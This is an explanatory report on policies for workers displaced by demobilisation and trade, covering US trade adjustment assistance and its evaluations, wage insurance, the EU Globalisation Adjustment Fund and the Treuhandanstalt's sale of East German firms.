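Many women did not leave their jobs by choice. In a federal survey near the end of the war, about three-quarters of women workers in the main war production areas said they wanted to keep working. Employers often laid women off first, and veterans had a legal claim to their old jobs. The low American unemployment rate of 1946 leaves out much of this job loss because it counts only people looking for work. British women had also lost jobs after the First World War, and by May 1919 they made up about three-quarters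 of the unemployed, according to Barry.

Demand was probably the main cause of the quick recovery, since the Employment Service filled too few jobs, and the GI Bill's schooling began too late, to explain it. But government policy created some of that demand. Wartime rationing and bond sales had helped households build up savings, Congress had cut income taxes, and the quick settlement of war contracts gave firms cash to hire with. Discharge pay, unemployment insurance and veterans' allowances together rose from an annual rate of $700 million before Japan's surrender to $6 billion afterwards. That was a large sum for the families who received it but only about 4 percent of civilian output.

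### The American transition after 1918

The United States had 4.4 million men in uniform when the First World War ended and had made few plans for releasing them. It discharged them by unit, starting with the 1.5 million still in training camps at home, so a man's unit mattered more than his length of service or family circumstances. The government dropped its economic controls just as quickly. The War Industries Board, which had directed production, closed at the end of 1918, and early in 1919 Congress cut most of the Employment Service's funding just as soldiers were looking for work.

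Barry calls the change in the American economy abrupt, and there were strikes and race riots in 1919. Many of the returning men found work in a boom, so lasting mass unemployment did not follow immediately. Prices rose steeply until the boom collapsed in 1920, and estimates of unemployment in 1921 range from about 9 to 12 percent.

After 1945 the government again lifted most production controls quickly, but it kept price controls into the middle of 1946. Prices jumped when Congress let these controls lapse and then restored them in a weaker form, and they ended the year about 18 percent higher. The next recession began in late 1948, so veterans of the Second World War had about three years to find steady work before a downturn, roughly twice as long as veterans of the First. They also had savings and benefits to fall back on while they looked.

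## Trade adjustment assistance: who qualified and who was reached

The GI Bill helped people because they had served in the war. In 1962 Congress created special help for civilians, but only for those who had lost their jobs to competition from imports. According to Equitable Growth, the president of the steelworkers' union, David McDonald, proposed this in 1954 to a commission on trade policy, which rejected it 16 to 1. John F. Kennedy, then a new senator, put a similar proposal into a bill, and his support for it helped him win organised labour's endorsement in 1960.

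President Kennedy wanted to negotiate large tariff cuts with other countries. Lower tariffs would help consumers and exporters, but some workers would lose their jobs to foreign competitors. The unions agreed to support the cuts if the government helped those workers. George Meany, who led the main union federation, the AFL-CIO, told senators that this help was "indispensable to our support of the trade program as a whole". The Office of Technology Assessment quotes him in *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (1987), its study of the programme's first 25 years.

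The Trade Expansion Act of 1962 promised generous benefits. An allowance, added to unemployment insurance, could replace up to 75 percent of a worker's previous wage for a year, and people in training could draw it for another 26 weeks. Training was free, and the government would pay to move a family to a job elsewhere. Kennedy said the program emphasized "adjustment" more than "assistance".

### From petition to training

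Workers could not claim these benefits just by showing that they had lost a job. Officials first had to certify the whole group they had worked with. Baicker and Rehavi (2004), in *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, describe the procedure after Congress revised it in 2002:

1. Three or more workers from a firm, or a representative such as their union, sent a petition to the Labor Department.
2. The department investigated the firm. Since 1974 the law had limited the time for this, at first to 60 days.
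3. The department ruled on the cause. The group qualified if people had lost their jobs, the firm's sales or output had fallen, and rising imports had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. Workers also qualified if their plant had moved to certain countries, or if they worked for a supplier or customer of an affected firm.
4. Each worker applied to a state agency, which checked that the certification covered them and calculated their benefits.
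5. When unemployment insurance ran out, the worker could draw a weekly allowance at the same rate for up to 78 weeks.
6. To draw the allowance the worker had to enrol in training, unless the agency granted a waiver. Congress had introduced this condition in 1988.

In 2001 the department certified about 145,000 workers, but only 33,000 took up benefits. Some of the others had probably already found work, and some did not want to train.

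Groups of workers with similar cases could also get opposite rulings on cause, depending on the investigator. GAO's *Dislocated Workers* (1992) found flaws in 63 percent of the investigations into petitions from 1990 and 1991, and the flaws were about as common in approvals as in denials. The economist Benjamin Hyman later found that some investigators were much more likely than others to approve petitions from the same industry.

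### How the legal test set the numbers

The 1962 Act required workers to prove that tariff cuts in a trade agreement were the major cause of a rise in imports, and that those imports were the major cause of their job losses. Congress had tightened this wording while negotiating the bill, and the Tariff Commission, which decided the early cases, interpreted it even more strictly. It approved none of the first 26 petitions. In November 1969 it began to apply the same law more generously and approved its first petitions, but by early 1975 it had certified only about 54,000 workers.

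The Trade Act of 1974 removed the first link and weakened the second, requiring only that imports had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. It also moved the decision to the Labor Department. Between 1975 and 1981 the department certified more than 1.3 million workers, about half of them in fiscal year 1980, when car makers were laying off workers across the country.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) calculated the share of applicants whom officials certified (numbers of workers to the nearest thousand):

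| Fiscal years | Share certified | Workers certified | Workers applying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 to March 1975 | 44% | 54,000 | 121,000 |
| 1979 | 65% | 140,000 | 215,000 |
| 1980 | 81% | 685,000 | 841,000 |
| 1981 | 14% | 51,000 | 355,000 |
| 1982 | 12% | 19,000 | 158,000 |
| 1986 | 55% | 93,000 | 168,000 |

These are shares of workers, and the share of petitions approved was quite different. GAO's *Information on the 1974 Trade Act Worker Adjustment Assistance Program Certification Process* (1982) reports that the department denied about 60 percent of the petitions it investigated in 1980 and about 85 percent in 1981. Most petitions failed even in 1980, the programme's best year, but some of the successful ones covered huge car plants.

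The decline after 1980 occurred under the same eligibility test. In 1981 President Reagan persuaded Congress to cut the allowance to the level of unemployment insurance and to start it only after that insurance ran out. Congress also passed a slightly stricter rule on whether imports had caused job losses, but repealed it before it took effect. GAO found no formal policy of denying more petitions, but concluded that the department's actions had created an atmosphere in which staff applied the law more conservatively. For a time an assistant secretary personally reviewed every petition covering 50 or more workers.

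The department explained the drop in approvals for car workers by saying that many petitions came from dealers and parts makers who did not qualify. But OTA found that only about 700 dealership workers had petitioned in 1981. The department had turned down 78 percent of workers from final assembly plants, the same share as from parts plants.

Certification could also come too late to be useful. In the late 1970s, seven months typically passed before anyone filed a petition, often because workers had not heard of the programme. The department then took five or six months instead of 60 days, and state agencies added two or three more. The first payment arrived 14 to 16 months after the layoff, when 50 to 70 percent of recipients were already back at work. About two-thirds eventually returned to their old jobs.

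Only 4 percent of the workers certified between 1975 and 1981 entered training. One survey found that two-thirds did not know the programme offered it. Congress had provided for a trust fund, fed by tariff revenue, to pay for the programme, but the White House budget office refused to set it up, and the states received no extra money for training. Training, moving costs and job searches outside the worker's home area received $43 million of the $3.9 billion spent on the programme in those seven years.

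In *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, a 1982 article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Dorn argued from this record that the programme mostly paid unionised workers during temporary layoffs. That was largely true of the 1970s, but OTA pointed out that waiting for a recall made sense for people whose old jobs paid more than any they could retrain for. When layoffs became permanent in the 1980s, more workers trained. About 18 percent of workers certified between 1982 and 1986 did so, helped by money Congress had set aside for training.

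### Reach during the rise in Chinese imports

Congress widened the programme again in 2002, as trade with China grew. The Congressional Budget Office expected the changes to raise certifications from 130,000 workers a year to about 200,000. But from 2004 to 2006 the programme covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training.

Economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimate that Chinese competition eliminated as many as 2 million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s. That total covers a longer period than the programme's three years of figures, so the two cannot be compared directly. If the losses were spread evenly over six years, about 333,000 workers lost their jobs each year, and the programme would have covered at most 39 percent of them and put 15 percent into training. Over ten years, the losses would be 200,000 a year and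 the shares 65 and 25 percent. These shares are too high, because the programme's figures include workers who lost their jobs to imports from any country, not just China.

On either assumption, at least three-quarters of the people who lost these jobs did not get training through the programme. Some would not have wanted it, and others found work without it. But certified workers were also an unusual group. Car and clothing workers made up nearly half of everyone certified between 1975 and 2002. In the late 1980s, 73 percent of recipients were union members, compared with 35 percent of other workers who had used up their unemployment insurance. GAO's *Certifying Workers for Adjustment Assistance* (1977) had already found that most nonunion workers did not know about the programme. Workers without a union also had nobody whose job was to file a petition.

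Until 2009 the programme also excluded most workers who produced services instead of goods. Congress admitted them in that year's stimulus law, which also extended income support during training to as much as two and a half years. In fiscal year 2010 the Labor Department certified about 280,000 workers, the most since 1980. The deep recession also raised this number by increasing the layoffs that could qualify.

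### Why the programme depended on trade votes

Congress usually improved the programme when a president needed votes for a trade bill. The 1974 changes came with a new fast-track procedure for approving trade agreements. In 1993, while President Clinton was seeking approval for the North American Free Trade Agreement, Congress added help for workers whose plants moved to Canada or Mexico. The 2002 expansion was a condition of renewing fast-track authority for President George W. Bush, and the 2015 extension was also part of a trade package.

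Members worried about job losses had the most influence before such a vote and lost much of it afterwards. Congress also gave the programme expiry dates, so its supporters had to keep asking for renewal. In the 1980s states had to apply for administrative money every year, which they said prevented them from hiring permanent staff to advise workers and tell them about the programme.

The unions should have been the programme's strongest defenders, but they wanted to save jobs, and it paid workers after their jobs had gone. Meany, who had called it indispensable in 1962, dismissed it as "burial insurance" in 1973. By then the country was running its first trade deficits in goods for decades, and very few workers had received any help.

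William Reinsch of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, has defended the programme since the 1970s but argues that neither side kept the bargain. The government rejected most early petitions, and the unions kept opposing trade agreements. The programme may still have reduced opposition to trade in the places it reached, since counties with more successful petitions later asked for less tariff protection.

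In April 1973 President Nixon proposed shrinking and eventually ending the trade programme, while giving all unemployed workers better benefits. Congress expanded the programme instead. President Reagan tried again in 1987 with a single scheme for all displaced workers. He proposed spending about twice as much as the government then spent on the trade programme and the general programme for displaced workers, but left out some benefits that trade-displaced workers already had. Congress kept the trade programme.

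### The lapse in 2022 and the 2026 bill

The 2015 law ended the programme in two stages. On July 1, 2021, most of the rules went back to an earlier, narrower version. The Department of Labor's *TAA Termination Fact Sheet* (2025) estimates that more than 40,000 workers, mostly in services, lost eligibility, as did about 23,000 production workers whose jobs had moved to countries that had no free trade agreement with the United States, such as China. A year later the department had to stop certifying anyone.

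Workers the department had already certified kept their benefits only if they had lost their jobs before July 1, 2022. About 1,400 workers at a Fiat Chrysler plant in Illinois were certified but still employed on that date, so they received no benefits. Workers and unions continued to file petitions, and by March 2025 the department had 1,147 that it could not investigate, covering 192,296 workers by the petitioners' count. Many came from banks, shops and software companies, and a working programme would probably have rejected some of them.

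On March 4, 2026, Linda Sánchez, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to restart the programme. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026) would let a single worker file a petition and would delete the word "importantly" from the causation test, so that imports need only have contributed to the layoffs. It would also cover agency staff, remote workers and workers whose firms had lost exports. The department could hire former colleagues of displaced workers to tell those workers about the benefits.

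These changes address many of the programme's old faults, but the bill still requires a ruling on what caused the job losses. All 19 cosponsors are Democrats, and the House sent the bill to its Ways and Means Committee. Unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The European fund

The European Union set up its own version, the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, in 2006. At first the fund helped people who had lost their jobs because of changes in world trade. In 2009 the EU extended it to people who had lost their jobs because of the financial crisis, and since 2021 it has covered any large restructuring, whatever the cause. The *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets out these changes.

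The fund decides eligibility by the number of jobs lost rather than the cause. Normally at least 200 people must have lost their jobs, for example in one company within four months. According to EUR-Lex's *European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers (2021-2027)*, the threshold was 500 until 2021. Governments can ask for exceptions in small labour markets or for groups of small firms. A worker from a company of 50 people will usually get nothing from the fund, even if the company closed for a reason that would have qualified a group of American workers for trade adjustment assistance.

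National governments apply to the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund on behalf of their workers. The European Commission assesses each application, and then the Parliament and Council must agree to release the money. The European Court of Auditors' *Has the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund delivered EU added value* (2013) judged this procedure too long for an emergency fund. It also found that a third of the money had replaced income support that national governments would have paid anyway.

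The EU has since simplified the procedure, but it can still be slow. When Liberty Steel Belgium went bankrupt, 507 workers lost their jobs in April 2025. The Commission proposed €2 million for them on March 2, 2026, almost eleven months later, according to Agence Europe's *Aid from European Globalisation Adjustment Fund proposed to support workers made redundant* (2026). Governments can start helping workers before the money arrives and be reimbursed later, so these workers may not have waited that long.

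The EU's fund is small. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement for a broader European Globalisation Adjustment Fund* (2026) reports that the fund has helped 181,167 people in 20 countries since 2007, at a cost of €727 million. That is about 9,500 people a year and €4,000 each. The American programme put several times as many people into training each year in the mid-2000s, in a country with a smaller population. This comparison is a little unfair to the EU, because the fund only supplements support from national governments and the much larger European Social Fund. The Commission says 81 percent of recent recipients found work within 18 months, but it does not say how many would have done so without the fund.

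Since May 2026 the fund can also help people before they lose their jobs. A company planning at least 200 redundancies can ask its government to apply for training and careers advice for the workers. This could avoid much of the delay, but the company has to pay the national share of the cost. According to the regulation, such companies are often in financial difficulty and cannot afford to help their workers alone. The fund's current rules expire at the end of 2027.

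### Should aid depend on the cause?

Kennedy argued for separate aid on grounds of fairness. Because the government had chosen to cut tariffs for the country's benefit, it owed something to the people harmed by that choice. This argument is much weaker for job losses that no government decision caused, and OTA asked whether workers who lost jobs to imports needed more help than those who lost them to automation.

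The evidence on need is mixed. In the 1970s people in the trade programme did no worse than other displaced workers. By the late 1980s they were out of work for longer and often took larger pay cuts, mainly because their plants had closed for good. Baicker and Rehavi conclude that it is unclear whether they fared worse than unemployed people of the same age, education and work history. Equitable Growth thinks trade did some extra harm because the losses fell on the same places at the same time. Both could be right, in which case a worker's age and the state of the local job market would be better guides to need than the cause of the layoff.

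The practical case against a test of cause is stronger, since the American test led to delays and inconsistent rulings for most of the programme's life. One remedy is to certify whole industries at once, but GAO warned in *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2007) that this would admit people whom trade had not harmed. Officials might also struggle to identify which of a company's workers had made a particular product, such as carbazole violet pigment 23, a good subject to special duties.

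In 2019 The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, proposed extending the programme to job losses from technology and from major changes in government policy. The Labor Department would keep a list of occupations affected by automation, and workers could apply alone or in groups. This would be fairer to the neighbour in OTA's example, but officials would still have to decide whether automation had caused each job loss. AI could change work in almost every industry, which strengthens Equitable Growth's case for a higher floor for everyone.

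Supporters of separate aid reasonably reply that Congress has been more willing to pay for a small group with a special claim than for everyone. Conservatives and business groups resisted even the trade programme, partly because they feared it would lead to a larger welfare state. Reinsch, who now favours folding it into unemployment insurance, warns that many others who say they favour this want to abolish the programme and leave the general system as it is. When the programme lapsed in 2022, Congress did not raise unemployment benefits for everyone else.

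## Trade adjustment assistance: what it did for those who received it

By the time Congress let the programme lapse in 2022, its opponents could cite three decades of discouraging evaluations. These evaluations compared people who had taken the aid or training with unemployed people who had not, and the results depended heavily on which unemployed people were chosen for comparison. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained*, avoided much of this problem and concluded that approval for aid had raised workers' earnings by about $50,000 over ten years.

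### The early comparisons

Mathematica, a research firm that evaluates government programmes, surveyed laid-off workers who had begun drawing trade aid in 1976 and compared them with jobless workers who received only unemployment insurance. According to Equitable Growth, Mathematica concluded in 1981 that the aid "did little to mitigate" recipients' losses. But hardly any recipients retrained in those years, so the study could show little about whether retraining helped.

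A second Mathematica study looked at recipients from the late 1980s, when more of them trained. Paul Decker and Walter Corson compared those who had trained with those who had not, and found no substantial gain in earnings from training three years after the workers' first unemployment claims. Leah Marcal reanalysed the data with more controls for workers' circumstances before the layoff and also found no gain in wages, but found that trainees were 12 percent more likely to find work than other recipients, and 9 percent more likely than people who had used up their unemployment insurance.

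In 2011 Kara Reynolds and John Palatucci compared recipients with similar displaced workers from a national household survey. They found no evidence that the programme as a whole helped people find jobs. Among recipients, however, training seemed to raise the chance of finding work by 10 to 12 percentage points and reduce the loss of earnings by 8 to 10 points, compared with not training.

All these comparisons are vulnerable to selection bias. Workers who quickly find a good job have no reason to apply for aid, so recipients tend to be people who would have struggled anyway. Comparing recipients who trained with those who did not may create the opposite bias, if the more determined workers choose training. Researchers can adjust for age and schooling, but their data rarely show how determined a worker was or whether a friend had promised them a job.

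### The 2012 evaluation

The Labor Department commissioned a much larger study from Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates. Eligible workers had a right to the aid, so the researchers could not assign it by lottery. Instead, Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012), in *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, matched recipients from 26 randomly chosen states with other manufacturing workers from the same areas. Both groups had lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006. The researchers used unemployment records for the first match, refined it with telephone interviews, and followed everyone for four years.

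The programme led more people to train. About 66 percent of recipients took some training, compared with 27 percent of the other group, and they spent an average of 49 weeks on it, compared with 6. By the end, 51 percent had gained a qualification, compared with 21 percent.

Recipients' earnings did not catch up with those of the comparison group. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, a 2013 paper by David Muhlhausen, gives the yearly figures from the evaluation. Recipients earned about $12,700 less in the first year, $13,000 less in the second, $7,500 less in the third and $3,300 less in the fourth. Much of the early gap arose because recipients were in class instead of at work. But only 37 percent of those who trained for an occupation found a job in it, and recipients' most recent jobs paid an average of $11.81 an hour, compared with $12.59 for the comparison group.

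The evaluators also compared recipients with people who had used up their unemployment insurance. Recipients worked about three weeks more than this group in the fourth year and earned about the same. The evaluators treated this result as an upper bound, because it relies on the assumption that the programme did not affect who used up their insurance. That assumption is hard to believe, since about 83 percent of recipients used up theirs, compared with 45 percent of the main comparison group, and the trade allowance started only when the insurance ran out. Some of these recipients could probably have found work earlier but stayed out of the job market to train.

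A companion analysis, the U.S. Department of Labor's *The Benefits and Costs of the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (2013), put the net loss to society at $53,802 per participant. It attributes the loss mainly to the long time participants spent out of work, but also to their lower wages afterwards. D'Amico and Schochet (2012), in *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*, calculated that for participants themselves to come out ahead, they would have had to earn at least $2,124 a year more than the main comparison group from the fifth year until they retired.

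D'Amico and Schochet warned that four years might be too short to judge training that often lasted two. Many trainees also had the bad luck to finish their courses during the Great Recession, while most of the comparison group had returned to work before it. Younger recipients had caught up with their comparison group by the middle of the third year, but older ones were still behind at the end of the fourth.

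### How Hyman used lenient and strict investigators

Hyman used the Labor Department's inconsistent rulings as a kind of lottery. The department assigned petitions mainly to whichever investigators had time, though it also considered their experience with a company or industry. A borderline group's approval therefore depended partly on whether it happened to get a lenient investigator.

Hyman linked petitions to Census Bureau earnings records for about 300,000 displaced workers from 24 states and Washington, D.C. The calculation has four steps:

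1. For each petition, work out what share of all their other cases the investigator approved. Leaving out the petition itself keeps its own merits from affecting the score.
2. Compare petitions only within the same narrow industry and adjust for the quarter in which workers filed them and for the investigator's experience in that industry.
3. Measure how much leniency affected approval. A petition whose investigator was 10 percentage points more lenient was about 6 points more likely to succeed.
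4. Compare the later earnings of workers who had lenient and strict investigators, and divide the gap by the difference in their chances of approval.

Suppose workers with the more lenient investigators later earn $600 a year more on average, and 6 percent of them won approval only because of their investigator. If approval caused the whole gap, those 6 percent gained an average of $10,000 a year ($600 ÷ 0.06).

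The method works only if an investigator's leniency affected approval, which it plainly did, and had no other connection with workers' earnings. If the department had sent workers with better prospects to lenient investigators, the programme would look more effective than it was. Hyman found that workers' characteristics before the layoff barely predicted how lenient their investigator was, and that workers with lenient and strict investigators had similar earlier earnings. Investigators with heavy caseloads were no more or less lenient than the others.

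The remaining assumption, which is harder to check, is that a lenient investigator is at least as likely as a strict one to approve any given petition. If one investigator favoured car plants and another clothing factories, their overall approval rates would be a poor guide to how they treated a particular petition. Hyman found that leniency raised approval in each subgroup of workers examined, but this cannot rule out exceptions in individual cases.

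Even if all these assumptions hold, the result applies only to petitions on which investigators could reasonably disagree. It provides little evidence about workers whose plant had obviously moved abroad. Some workers in the doubtful cases may have lost their jobs partly to automation.

### What approval was worth

Approved workers gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers whose petitions had failed. Roughly two-thirds of the gain came from working more and the rest from higher pay. The yearly advantage shrank and had disappeared by the tenth year. A later version from the Census Bureau, *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained* (2022), reports the same gain and decline.

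In states where training usually lasted longer, the gains did not fade in this way. Hyman suspects that short vocational courses taught skills for which demand soon fell. This is plausible, but states with longer courses may have differed in other ways. D'Amico and Schochet also found no sign over four years that longer training led to better results.

Approval also made workers in high-unemployment counties about 30 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and about 50 points more likely to change industry. Hyman did not find that they simply took local jobs that other unemployed workers would have got, though the study could not fully test this.

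Some of these figures look too large. The estimated gain from approval averaged $10,256 a year in the years after training, for workers who had earned about $26,900 before their layoff. Only about half of eligible workers took up a significant benefit, according to D'Amico and Schochet, so those who did would have had to gain about twice as much, or three-quarters of their old pay, to produce that average. Hyman takes the low take-up as a sign that the estimate understates the programme's benefits, but it could also mean the estimate is too high. Nine years of such gains would also total far more than the cumulative estimate of $50,000, perhaps partly because that estimate counts years missing from the records as zero earnings.

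Hyman estimated the programme's yearly return to society at between 0 and 9.1 percent, assuming that each dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 25 to 75 cents. On those assumptions the programme at least broke even, whereas Mathematica had found a large loss.

### Why the results disagree

The studies' different lengths explain only part of their disagreement. The workers in Hyman's study were ahead soon after they finished training, while the recipients in the 2012 evaluation were still behind in their fourth year. The recession probably accounts for some of the difference, since Hyman's data cover two decades and the evaluation followed people who all lost their jobs within about two years.

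The choice of comparison group seems to matter more. When Hyman compared approved and denied workers, adjusting for some of their differences, the approved ones earned $964 a year less after training. He found a large gain only when he compared workers whose cases went to lenient investigators with workers whose cases went to strict ones. Approved workers seem to have had worse prospects from the start, which makes sense if the department was approving people from industries that were losing business to imports. The 2012 evaluators matched workers on many characteristics but acknowledged that unobserved differences might have biased their results.

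Hyman's design handles these hidden differences better, so it is a better guide to whether approval helped, though it is less reliable on how much it helped. The 2012 evaluation is still useful for showing how much income people lose during long training and how badly training can turn out for those who finish in a recession.

### Wage insurance for workers over 50

Long training makes less sense for people close to retirement. In 2002 Congress added a pilot wage insurance scheme for older workers, and in 2009 it made the scheme permanent with looser rules. The scheme paid up to half the difference between a worker's old and new wages for up to two years. Someone who had earned $50,000 and took a job at $40,000 could get $5,000 a year. In most years, workers could receive no more than $10,000 in total and earn no more than $50,000 in the new job.

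The subsidy makes a lower wage offer more attractive and gives people a reason to search harder. Finding work quickly matters because offers tend to get worse the longer someone is out of work. But the subsidy could also push people into poor jobs that they would keep after it ran out.

In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) studied wage insurance using records of 76,500 workers. Workers qualified only if they were at least 50 when they started the new job, so the economists compared people who had lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. The two groups should have been almost identical except that the older one could get wage insurance immediately. The economists left out people who turned 50 soon after their layoff, because those workers became eligible partway through their search.

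Disability insurance complicated the comparison. Its rules also loosen at 50, and some people who can get disability benefits stop working. The economists therefore measured the same change at age 50 among workers whose petitions the Labor Department had denied. These workers faced the same disability rules but could not get wage insurance. Subtracting their result from that of the approved workers should leave the effect of wage insurance alone. Two years after the layoff, the figures were:

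| Change at age 50 | Approved workers | Denied workers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a job | +8.8 points | −7.7 points | 16.5 points |
| Earnings as a share of old earnings | +7.0 points | −7.1 points | 14.1 points |

Over the first two years, eligibility for wage insurance raised the share of workers with a job by 8 to 17 percentage points. Equitable Growth reports this as 8 to 17 percent, but the paper and Liberty Street Economics, the New York Federal Reserve's blog, both give percentage points. If half of a group has work, a rise of 10 percentage points brings the share to 60 percent, while a rise of 10 percent brings it to 55 percent.

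The employment effect had disappeared by the end of the fourth year. By then, not counting the subsidy, eligible workers had earned $18,260 more than the $68,630 earned by similar ineligible workers, a difference of about 27 percent. Most of the gain came from returning to work about three months sooner. Their new jobs paid no less than those of ineligible workers, so the fear about poor jobs seems to have been wrong. Wage insurance also did not move people into growing industries as hoped, at least for people of this age. Most workers changed industry whether or not they were eligible.

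A large part of the $18,260 is a correction based on the denied workers. A chart in the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* shows their earnings falling about $14,000 behind at age 50 by the end of the fourth year. Without the correction, approved workers gained only about $4,000. If denied workers turned to disability benefits more than approved workers would have, perhaps because they had no other help, the full estimate is too high. The economists checked this at age 55, when the disability rules loosen again but wage insurance does not change. Approved workers' employment fell at 55 by about as much as denied workers' had at 50, which suggests that the correction is roughly right.

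### How wage insurance could pay for itself

Hyman and colleagues added up what the government spent and saved per eligible worker, including those who never claimed. Payments probably averaged about $2,970 and administration cost about $149, while the government saved about $10,818 over four years. Slightly more than half of the savings came from lower unemployment payments, and the rest came from tax on the extra earnings. The scheme still paid for itself when they excluded denied workers and counted only the smaller gain among approved ones.

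This result may not hold for a much larger scheme. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible for wage insurance, so they had little effect on other people's chances of finding work. If millions of workers could claim it, some would take jobs that other unemployed people would have got, and employers might offer lower wages because the government would make up part of the lost pay. The government could also save less on workers outside the trade program, whose unemployment benefits usually end after 26 weeks. Approved trade workers could draw benefits for much longer, so the government could save more by getting them back to work.

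The same researchers found weaker results with a simpler method. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) compared approved workers in Virginia who lost their jobs at ages 45 to 49 with those who lost them at 50 to 54, 2,030 workers in all. For about three years the older group was more likely to be employed, but afterwards its employment was equal or slightly lower, and its earnings were lower. The 2024 paper points out that earnings after a layoff decline with age, so comparing whole age groups hides part of the benefit. The Virginia comparison is also mostly between wage insurance and training, which many of the younger workers took. If both lead to similar results in the long run, wage insurance has the advantage of getting people back to work sooner.

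Wage insurance schemes in other countries did less well, perhaps because of their rules. Canada offered a random sample of displaced workers in five cities a 75 percent subsidy, but only if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. Few people claimed it, and the effects were modest. Germany required workers to apply before they started the new job, and few claimed there either. The permanent American scheme had neither rule, and over 40 percent of its eligible workers who found jobs took longer than Canada's 26-week limit. Even so, only about half of the workers who qualified for trade aid knew about wage insurance, and about 30,000 people received payments between 2009 and 2021.

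### Did aid soften opposition to trade?

The 2012 evaluators estimated a large loss, but they thought the programme's benefits would exceed its costs if it had made even a fairly modest contribution to passing free-trade policies. Political scientists have since found some evidence that the aid affected voters and firms.

In one of three of these studies that Equitable Growth describes, Yotam Margalit found that voters in the 2004 presidential election punished the governing party more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for jobs lost in other ways. The effect was larger where the Labor Department had denied a larger share of applicants, and Margalit rejected the explanation that denial rates were simply higher in Democratic-leaning counties. Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc, using 25 years of data, found that counties where more petitions for aid succeeded asked for less tariff protection.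 Rejected petitions had no such effect.

Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that Donald Trump, who campaigned against existing trade deals, won a smaller share of the vote in counties with higher approval rates for trade adjustment assistance, in both the 2016 Republican primary and the general election. The effect was statistically significant but modest.

Counties with higher approval rates may still have differed in other ways. For example, strong local unions may have both helped with petitions and influenced how people voted. The results also concern local votes and requests for tariffs, which are only indirectly related to the trade laws that the evaluators had in mind. The programme's clearest effect on those laws was in Congress, where expanding it helped win votes for trade bills.

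Softer opposition to a trade policy is a benefit only if the policy was a good one. Equitable Growth argues that politicians used the programme as an excuse not to consider policies that might have prevented job losses. For example, the government could have used special safeguards against the surge in Chinese imports but did not. If it should have, the aid did some harm by making the surge easier to accept.

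### The case for abolition

In *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, a 2013 paper for Heritage, Muhlhausen argued that Congress should let the programme expire. Muhlhausen pointed out that the 2012 evaluation agreed with three earlier ones, that recipients earned less than similar workers for four years, and that the programme cost society far more than it returned. Muhlhausen suggested that employers might value work experience more than the training, and argued that the recession did not explain the poor results because it had hurt both groups.

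The recession hurt both groups, but it came at a worse time for the trainees. Muhlhausen's total for lost earnings also includes the years when many recipients were studying full time, and any long course would look bad if the count stopped soon after it ended. Muhlhausen reports, but gives little weight to, the finding in two of the three earlier studies that trainees were more likely to get jobs. All four studies relied on comparisons that could not fully account for recipients' poorer prospects. Hyman's study, published five years later, was the first strong evidence that this had affected the results.

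The critics still have a good argument about cost. Even on Hyman's figures, the return to society could be close to zero, and the gains from training did not last. For older workers, training was probably a poor use of two years. These are reasons to offer younger workers longer or better courses and older workers wage insurance, but they do not require abolishing the programme. When Congress let the programme lapse in 2022, wage insurance lapsed too, two years before a national study found that it had paid for itself.

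## The Treuhandanstalt: owning and selling East Germany's firms

In July 1990 the Treuhandanstalt owned about 8,000 firms with some four million employees, roughly half of East Germany's workforce. It could decide who managed each firm, who bought it and whether it closed, whereas the officials who ran trade adjustment assistance dealt with workers after they were laid off and had no say over the firms. Unlike the officials who sold American war plants after 1945, the Treuhandanstalt also had to keep its property running and cover the wages until it found a buyer.

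### How a citizens' trust became a sales agency

The idea for the Treuhandanstalt came from people close to East Germany's opposition movement, who wanted a trust to protect citizens' shares in state property. The Round Table, where opposition groups met the established organisations before the first free elections, took up the idea in February 1990, and Hans Modrow's socialist government founded the agency in March. According to the political scientist Roland Czada's *Von der sozialistischen Planökonomie zur sozialen Marktwirtschaft*, the West German government also pressed for it, because western companies were already signing contracts with East German firms without any legal basis. Modrow's government thought the job was mostly bookkeeping that 150 lawyers and finance specialists could do, but two years later the agency had about 4,000 staff.

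On June 17, 1990, the freely elected parliament gave the Treuhandanstalt a different purpose. The new law called for privatisation "as quickly and extensively as possible" (translation from German History in Documents and Images, *The Privatization of the GDR Economy*). The agency had to sell firms, make them competitive, and close those it could not save. Only the preamble still mentioned that citizens might receive a share of whatever was left after restructuring costs.

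In the autumn of 1990 the Treuhandanstalt's president, Detlev Rohwedder, valued its property at 600 billion Deutsche Mark (DM), and the federal government hoped that sales would pay for unification. The agency's opening accounts, completed in 1992, showed that restructuring and selling the firms would cost nearly DM250 billion more than they were worth.

### Who controlled it

The treaty that unified Germany in October 1990 made the agency a federal public body with its own legal personality. Under Article 25 (gesetze.legal, *Art 25 EinigVtr*), the finance minister supervised it in agreement with the economics minister. Its supervisory board included representatives of federal ministries, the eastern states, trade unions, banks and large companies. The finance ministry could review decisions on the largest firms, but Mergele, Hennicke and Lubczyk (2023), in *The Big Sell*, found signs that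 it seldom did.

Much of the coordination was informal. From March 1991 the agency met regularly with the chancellor's office and the heads of the eastern state chancelleries. Union representatives on the board, often backed by the states, argued against particular closures. These protests rarely led to a plan for a whole industry or region, like those some coal districts have had. More often, Czada writes, the agency sold the firm faster, at almost any price, and helped set up a scheme for the workers who lost their jobs.

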